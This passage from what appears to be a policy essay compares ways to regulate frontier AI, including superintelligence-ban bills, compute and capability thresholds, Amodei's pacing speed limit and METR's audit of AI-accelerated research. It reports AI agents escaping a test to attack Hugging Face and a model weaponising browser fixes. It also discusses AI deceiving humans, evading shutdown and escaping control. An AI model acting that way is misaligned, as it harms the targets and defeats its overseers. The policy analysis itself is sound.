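How much that matters depends on what a trailing model can do, and the recent evidence is worrying. Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet shipped to users, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 produced them for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It was the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking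 ability but about half a year behind the best closed ones, so a limit that applied only to the leading models would not have covered it.

A limit fixed at the level of GPT-4 would cover GLM-5.3, but also nearly every other useful model of 2026. It could not realistically be enforced on models whose weights have been published, because anyone may already have a copy. A government could still stop a company within its reach from publishing new ones.

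### Possible repairs

A government could keep a frozen copy of the reference model and run it on the same tests as each new one. This would remove any doubt about which version of GPT-4 the rule meant. It would also help when a benchmark becomes saturated, because officials could run the old model on a harder replacement to find the score that now marks the limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and they suspected that HumanEval had reached that point by May 2025.

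The regulator would need the weights, or a promise from the company to keep the old version available. It would also have to decide how much elicitation (effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test) to allow, because new software tools can improve an old model's results. The reference would still become outdated, but legislators who wanted to raise the limit could freeze a newer model and say exactly how much more they were permitting.

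Another fix is to cover the top N developers, such as the five whose best models score highest. Inspectors would have a constant number of companies to check and could look at internal projects as well as released models. But N is hard to choose. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest training run will take between 5% and 50% of all the compute used to train released models in a year. At 50%, at most two developers could train at that scale, and at 5%, up to twenty could. They expect the number of such developers to grow. With twenty, a top-five rule would leave out fifteen that are nearly as capable, and a company could escape its duties just because a rival overtook it.

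A dated list is the easiest option to define. Officials would name models and versions, and the rule would apply to those and to anything that matches one of them on stated tests. A list also goes out of date. With the leading model changing every seven weeks, a list revised every six months would miss three or four changes on average, so officials would need the power to add a model between revisions, much as the Commission can designate one under the AI Act.

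The main advantage of a list is that it can have different rules for adding and removing models. If a listed model stays on the list until officials decide that it is safe to remove, a competitor's progress no longer exempts it automatically. With Kumar and Manning's median figures and a line at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest run, the list would gain about 60 models between 2025 and 2028, far fewer than the number above a fixed threshold of 10^25. A regulator could probably keep up with 60 models. But keeping a model with published weights on the list would achieve little unless the duties also applied to the people who run or modify copies of it.

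## Banning superintelligence: what the word means in statements and bills

Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, so officials enforcing a ban would have no existing model to compare with a new one. Supporters accept this because they want the law in place before such a system exists. Officials would therefore have to rely on the law's definition of superintelligence, and the definitions in the main statements and bills of 2025 and 2026 differ widely.

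### The definitions side by side

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, in effect an open-ended pause, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it.

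Three weeks earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced S. 2938, a testing bill whose text appears in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States, and Alex Sobel MP introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain. Both would ban superintelligence.

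| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Prohibition until both conditions are met |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | AI that works autonomously for long stretches, can "match or exceed" humans "across most domains or tasks", *and* might alter itself to escape control | None directly; government testers watch for it |
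| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that can "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", *or* can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| Sanders-Casar bill as introduced, 23 September 2026 | AI that "exceeds" humans "across most domains", *or* could "destroy or disempower humanity" | Permanent ban |
| UK bill, September 2026 | AI that can seriously damage national security by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities | Permanent ban |

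These texts define superintelligence by performance, comparing the system with people, or by outcome, describing what the system could do to the people in charge. The Statement uses a performance definition, and the UK bill uses an outcome definition. S. 2938 mostly uses a performance definition but adds a loss-of-control condition. The Sanders-Casar bill has one definition of each kind, joined by "or", so a system that meets either would be illegal.

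The main difficulty with a performance definition is deciding which people to compare the system with. A system may beat the average adult at most tasks years before it beats the best specialist in each field. The Statement uses "all humans" as the comparison, while the American bills refer only to human performance.

An outcome definition avoids the comparison and more closely matches what people fear, since a system could defeat a police force without being good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. But nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets the definition, and the word "can" is ambiguous. If a model on a sealed computer could disable an army's communications only once someone connected it to the internet, two officials might reasonably disagree about whether it "can" do so now.

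### How the American wording changed

S. 2938 would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines superintelligence so that the department knows what to look out for. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to propose responses, "including potential nationalization". A loose definition does little harm in a bill of this kind because the definition itself imposes no duties.

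The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September reuses much of that definition. It keeps "match or exceed" and the phrase about systems that somebody could "easily" modify to qualify. But it leaves out the conditions on autonomy and self-modification, widens "most domains" to "a broad range", and adds a prison sentence.

The sponsors used other wordings on the same day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders also wrote on X of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Far fewer systems would fit the wording on X than would match people across a broad range of tasks.

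The introduced bill dropped "match" and restored "most". The new wording appears in the sponsors' release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Suppose officials had agreed on a list of 100 domains. A model that equalled skilled people in 40 of them and trailed in the rest would be illegal under the summary, if 40 counts as a broad range, but legal under the introduced wording. Even a model that equalled people in all 100 would fall outside the introduced bill's performance definition, because it would exceed them in none.

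The change makes the ban easier to defend as a ban on superintelligence. The earlier wording came close to banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human ability in all areas. Several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and one executive thinks his company may already have built it.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The bill, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and impose three restrictions.

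The permanent ban on superintelligence applies to nothing that exists, at least on its sponsors' reading. A second ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Three reports, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, between them mention the following:

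- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- unauthorised hacking
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
- evading shutdown commands

One of these traits is enough for a system to be banned. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Del Schlangen, who wrote the article, thinks this would outlaw today's leading models. He cites the sponsors, who say in their release that AI models can already break into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. He grants that people could argue over what "greatly" accelerating research means, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

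I think he is right about the wording, and the word "possess" extends the ban beyond company laboratories. If GLM-5.3's ability to attack browsers counts as a precursor trait, a student with a copy on a university computer possesses a banned system. So the definition of superintelligence hardly matters for today's models, because the list of precursors would already cover them.

The bill's remaining restriction is the pause, which applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Systems already on the market could apparently stay there, but a developer who retrained one to correct a fault would seem to be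 breaking the law.

The compute threshold has the same weakness that the comparison with GPT-4 showed. The pause would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores almost the same.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. These accounts give no fixed end date, so the length of the pause would depend largely on the president, who appoints the department's head. A president who opposed the law could shorten the pause by quickly staffing the department with people who favoured light rules, while one who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

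The bill's penalty for companies, which its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", would be loss of the right to operate, forced dissolution and confiscation of assets. Decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other staff could be banned from the industry for ten years. The department could also order a developer to disable a dangerous system or take it off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

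The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two supporters of the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but preferred what its head called "a more measured approach".

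Both versions were still in committee when Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the agenda on the first day of the new Congress, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" covering only AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

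President Trump could veto either. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A future law that used the word without defining it could now apply to almost any AI.

### The British bill

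The campaign group ControlAI wrote the UK bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one without government sponsorship. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the draft from before the bill reached Parliament, and its definition is almost word for word the same as the introduced bill's, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

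Under the draft, a system would count as superintelligent if it defeated the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Because it would be too late to act after such a defeat, the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor.

**Resources** are measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary would have to list computing capacity as one. Large suppliers, such as cloud companies, would keep a register of who gets how much and for what purpose, and every supplier would have to report suspected offences.

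**Skills** are abilities whose growth suggests superintelligence is getting closer. The four in the draft are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. They count only if the system can use them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement in them, for instance by filtering training data and by not rewarding the behaviour in training. An improvement is material if an expert in AI testing would consider it meaningful.

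**Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft requires only automated AI research to be treated as an accelerant. Anyone who intentionally pursued it would face the same penalties as someone who built superintelligence.

Those penalties go up to life imprisonment. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with £10 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to £1 billion, then about £1.4 million a day. The court would also have to order the model destroyed, except for any evidence investigators needed.

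The offence is wider than the definition suggests, because it covers recklessness and "facilitating" superintelligence, which includes work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. For example, a security company might train an AI to break into its clients' systems, with their consent, so that the company can repair the weaknesses. The AI could use the same ability against people who have not consented. If the training made the system meaningfully better at unauthorised access, the company might be guilty of facilitating superintelligence, and the draft rules out good intentions as a defence.

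Inspectors could enter business premises, test any AI system there and forbid the developer from watching. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction when a system's capabilities approached a dangerous level, even if its developer had broken no rule. Each direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reporting to Parliament. But activity carried out wholly abroad would not by itself be an offence, so a developer that trained its models in Texas could continue.

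More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. No outlet appears to have reported a vote that day. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had already described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support.

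### Can anyone count "better than humans"?

A court applying the words "most domains" would need a list of domains and a pass mark for each. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) come closest to providing them in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, and test models on each with tasks adapted from human tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

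| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This is progress towards a definition that two officials could apply in the same way. But whether a model matches people in "most domains" still depends on the pass mark. GPT-5 matches people in two of the ten domains if it needs full marks, four if the pass mark is 7, and eight if it is 4. Legislators would have to choose the pass mark, and the psychology doesn't establish which one corresponds to danger.

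A high total can also hide a missing ability. A model could reach 90% with no ability to store new memories, because it would lose only a tenth of the marks. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can cover a gap in one ability with strength in another. For example, a model with a very large working memory can hold so much text at once that it seems to remember, although it forgets everything when the session ends.

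A larger obstacle is that the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a score of 100% only shows that a system satisfies "match". Under the Sanders-Casar wording as introduced, officials would need a second scale to measure how far a system exceeds people. In mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, that scale would have to use research problems that few people can check.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

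OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, also disputed the label, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

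Whether Astra is AGI has legal consequences under some of these definitions and none under others.

The Statement on Superintelligence clearly does not cover a model that, at least with the standard harness, fails more than a third of a test that people solve completely. Such a model does not outperform all humans on essentially all tasks.

S. 2938 is harder to apply. Its definition includes AI that developers can "easily" modify to have the listed abilities, and switching harnesses is one of the easiest modifications, so the 99.9% would probably count as evidence. People would still dispute whether Astra matches humans in most domains and whether it meets the self-modification condition, which requires only that the AI could "potentially" alter itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control.

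The Sanders-Casar summary of 3 September would very likely have covered Astra, because the model is among the strongest in mathematics, programming and much else, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range. Under the bill as introduced, the prosecutor would have to show that Astra exceeds people in most domains, which would be much harder, especially if the comparison is with specialists. But the list of precursors would probably make it unnecessary to show this.

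Nobody has shown that Astra can disempower humanity or defeat the British state. The nearest evidence about current systems is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The sponsors say there were more than 1,000 agents and complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Harming a company falls far short of rendering an army ineffective, but the incident also suggests that the relevant system may be a group of agents. The UK draft defines an AI system loosely enough to treat a thousand cooperating agents as one system, while a test of a single copy of the model could miss what they can do together.

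### The case for a ban, and the objections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, argues that people may be unable to control a superintelligence. He sees few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and he expects capable systems to seek power and resist shutdown because both help with nearly any goal. If he is right, it would be too late to test a superintelligence after building it.

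When the Statement came out, Yoshua Bengio said that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people, and that the public should have a much stronger say. Stuart Russell, author of a standard AI textbook, said the Statement was not a ban in the usual sense. He described it as requiring adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

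Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, goes further, and the UK draft reflects his position. Under the draft, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless would count only precautions against creating a superintelligence in the developer's favour, and would disregard those meant to manage one after its creation.

Dean Ball, co-author of the paper on entity-based regulation, objects that such statements are too vague to turn into policy. Supporters can answer that the Statement was never a statute, and that the UK bill shows how to write one by listing precursors and leaving the details to regulations. I find this only half convincing, because the regulations would settle which precautions developers must take, but criminal liability would still depend on what counts as a "meaningful" improvement, and experts disagree about that.

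Another objection is that officials can detect superintelligence only after somebody has built it. The list of precursors is again the reply, and it is stronger here because hacking skill and automated research can be measured today and would presumably both grow before a system could defeat a government. The drawback is over-coverage, since the earlier a warning sign appears, the more ordinary software shares it. This is why the Sanders-Casar list covers models that people already use.

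The most divisive objection concerns power. Ball argues that the Statement's conditions could lead to a state-approved monopoly, because establishing that superintelligence is safe requires research close to it, and governments would choose who does that research. The nationalisation option in S. 2938 shows that this is plausible. Sanders replies that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" already holds this power. The UK draft answers the objection more precisely. Its prohibitions bind the Crown, so the government could not lawfully build what it forbids others to build. However, a later Parliament could still exempt a state laboratory, and officials could still misuse the new inspection and emergency powers.

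The most influential objection in Washington is competition from foreign rivals. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, and some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Hinton's argument, if correct, undermines the idea of winning, because a country gains nothing from being first to build a superintelligence it cannot control. But many officials do not accept his premise, and a government that doubts it will want to keep the option of building superintelligence.

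The sponsors' more practical reply is that the bills are a first step, and ControlAI describes its domestic bill the same way. The American bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, and the UK draft would require ministers to convene an international meeting on it every six months. Most of the detailed treaty designs would enforce such a ban by limiting computing power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would have companies and governments slow AI development rather than ban superintelligence.

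Until there is an international agreement, a national ban mostly restrains the country that passes it. Moonshot could keep training models like Kimi K2.5 in China, and Americans could download them, although possessing one with a precursor trait might be a crime.

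## Limits on AI that builds AI, and on the pace of progress

Casar's "skinny bill" would restrict only one route to superintelligence, the use of AI to build its own successors. The full Sanders-Casar bill and the UK draft already treat automated AI research as a precursor to superintelligence. The extreme case of such research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work.

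Like the other precursors, automated AI research comes before superintelligence, and legislators can describe it now because companies already do a limited version of it. Its timing also matters. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research just as extremely dangerous abilities emerge and existing alignment techniques (methods of making AI behave as people intend) stop working.

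AI that builds AI is hard to limit because the activity comes in degrees. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) describes a progression from people doing research with AI's help, to AI doing most of the work under supervision, to AI designing, training and testing its successor alone. Parekh thinks the industry has reached the middle stage. A limit has to draw a line somewhere along that progression.

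### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a July 2026 letter of that name. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

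On 30 November he turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, has a detailed list of what they would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
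2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block release, and also internal training and use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in large banks.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.
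5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and would block the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

The fourth principle limits an activity, while the fifth limits capability, much as companies' own thresholds do. Amodei prefers the fifth to a cap on compute. The fifth would let the agency stop a model without showing that the model posed an imminent danger.

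Anthropic has started to apply parts of this to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. The company has also delayed the pretraining (the long first phase of training, mostly on text) of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Parekh reports that Amodei regards these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

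### How much would a wait slow things down?

A waiting period doesn't stop AI from building AI, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and that the next model needs more than W days of work. During a wait of W days, the researchers finish what would have taken W/s days with the new model. The wait therefore delays the next model by

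W × (1 − 1/s) days.

If s is 1.5, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays progress by about five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. Holding back a model that is barely better than the last one causes almost no delay. As s grows, the delay approaches the full length of the wait, so the rule has the most effect when progress is closest to runaway growth. The delay would be smaller if the developer was short of chips rather than ideas, because the wait could overlap with training runs it had already planned.

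The wait also limits how often one model can help build a better one, which can then help build another. Each step takes at least W days, so a year allows about 26 steps with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is fair in this respect. But the rule does not limit how much each model may improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reported.

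### OpenAI's rising limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, see reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the text, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques earned more trust and people's own abilities developed. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more capable than people could understand.

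OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, which makes it more useful for stopping a run than tests that need a finished model.

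This measure has serious weaknesses as a legal limit, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A perplexity score also does not show how far a system exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests that the safeguards focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. It does not say who would enforce any of this.

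### What counts as using a model to improve the next?

Measures of AI's part in AI research give very different impressions.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code (code accepted into its main software) that Claude writes | Over 80% (June 2026) | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, with its own index |
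| Staff productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI | About 12 times (October 2026) | Staff, in informal polls |
| Speed of progress, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | METR |
| Share of the speed-up that comes from AI | About 80%, very uncertain | METR |

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its estimates in November. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic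 using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence.

The volume of code is a poor measure of how much AI has automated or sped up research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Progress has not sped up nearly that much. If a law defined automated research by the share of code that AI writes, Anthropic would already be well over most limits a legislator might choose, although METR found that its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

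Amodei's proposal is based on use instead of shares, but "use" is also hard to define. If a new model suggests the next few lines while an engineer writes training software, it is helping to improve a later model, so a literal reading of the speed limit covers code completion. This is the least worrying kind of help, because the engineer still decides what to build, and probably the most common. The company could easily comply by giving its engineers the previous model until the wait ended.

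Running experiments is closer to what Amodei fears. An AI agent might start hundreds of small training runs, read the results and choose the settings for the next batch while a researcher checks in once a day. The runs would show up in the company's computing records, and two officials would probably agree that the rule covered them, but they might disagree about the safety exception. An experiment that teaches a model not to cheat on its tasks may also make it better at those tasks. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of which its models found. That is a good example of exempt work, but the repairs might also make later training runs more reliable. Officials could forbid developers to use such results in the next model until the wait was over, but that would delay the safety improvements that the exception is supposed to protect.

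The hardest activity to limit is asking a model which research directions to pursue, because no rule could separate this from an ordinary conversation. A researcher might describe five ideas to the new model, read its one-page answer and drop four of them. This takes almost no computing power and produces no code, yet it might affect the next model more than a month of code completion. It is also the closest of these activities to full recursive self-improvement, because a person who always follows the model's advice is no longer really deciding.

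The cases suggest that the rule would work better as a limit on access. During the wait, only named safety and security staff could use the new model. Officials would then have to check who logged in, which is much easier than judging what each use was for. But a safety researcher could still pass the model's advice to a colleague.

The phrase "significantly more capable" also leaves a loophole. If the law compared each model with the one before, a developer could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the best one that has already completed a wait would prevent this. The law would also have to cover unfinished versions of a model, which can be useful before training officially ends, and the use of a new model's output to train the next one.

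### Who could check?

All of this happens inside the company, so a regulator who saw only released products would learn almost nothing about compliance. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company may remove some material, such as customer data and certain details of model design. METR may publicly disagree with a removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

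METR's November assessment, which Anthropic arranged separately, shows both the value of access and its limits. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A developer has an obvious reason to report a figure just under a threshold. The public cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster (full statement in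 ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

This is a good reason for the evaluators to answer to a government, which could see the evidence without publishing it. There would still be too few evaluators, though. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, by comparison, get teams of resident examiners. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, also doubts that the access is fully like an employee's, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies still have intellectual property to hide. Checking a login rule would take far fewer people than auditing a whole company, but a rival government would not have even this much access.

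### Too slow or too fast

Casar answered Amodei's second essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Miotti had already rejected pacing after the first essay, arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. If nobody can make such a system safe, he is right, because a delay would only postpone the danger. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and that an extra year or two of alignment work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. The exception for safety work gives him some support, because during the wait the newest model would speed up only that work.

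Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026), but a waiting period by itself would not prevent a model from building its successor alone on day 91. Only the agency's power to block a model could do that. The UK draft is stricter because it would make intentionally pursuing automated AI research a crime. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will become, so approving models one by one would give companies an undeserved endorsement. This is a strong argument against the testing and threshold principles, but a weaker one against the wait, which applies to every sufficiently better model whether or not anyone has found it dangerous.

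Industry critics think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that nobody would restrain the officials with the power to stop a model. Amodei replies that the rules would apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Hot Air reports a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the computation used to train today's leading models. If so, the legislation undercuts his reply, since dozens of models have passed that threshold, but raising it would fix the problem.

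Critics who want strict laws distrust Anthropic too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law, and that getting his principles into law will be one of his top priorities.

The hardest objection for Amodei is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. He writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, so a 90-day wait equals between a quarter and a half of the lead. The actual delay per model would be shorter, 30 days in the example above, but it would recur with every generation. Amodei would respond by tightening export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. Miotti would also use the West's control over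 chips, to verify and enforce an international ban.

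## Capability red lines: how they are written and what happens when one is reached

Amodei's plan would put capability thresholds into law. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had voluntary thresholds since 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at its highest danger level for the first time, so there is now a case of a company reaching its own red line.

A capability red line prohibits AI systems from having a particular ability, or allows it only under stated safeguards. It differs from a red line on behaviour, which limits what a system does, and a red line on use, which limits what people do with the system. Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to shut down a power company. A capability line applies to the model even if it has never attacked anyone. A behaviour line applies if the model attacks the company, or would do so when asked. A use line applies to the person who asks.

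### What the best-known lists contain

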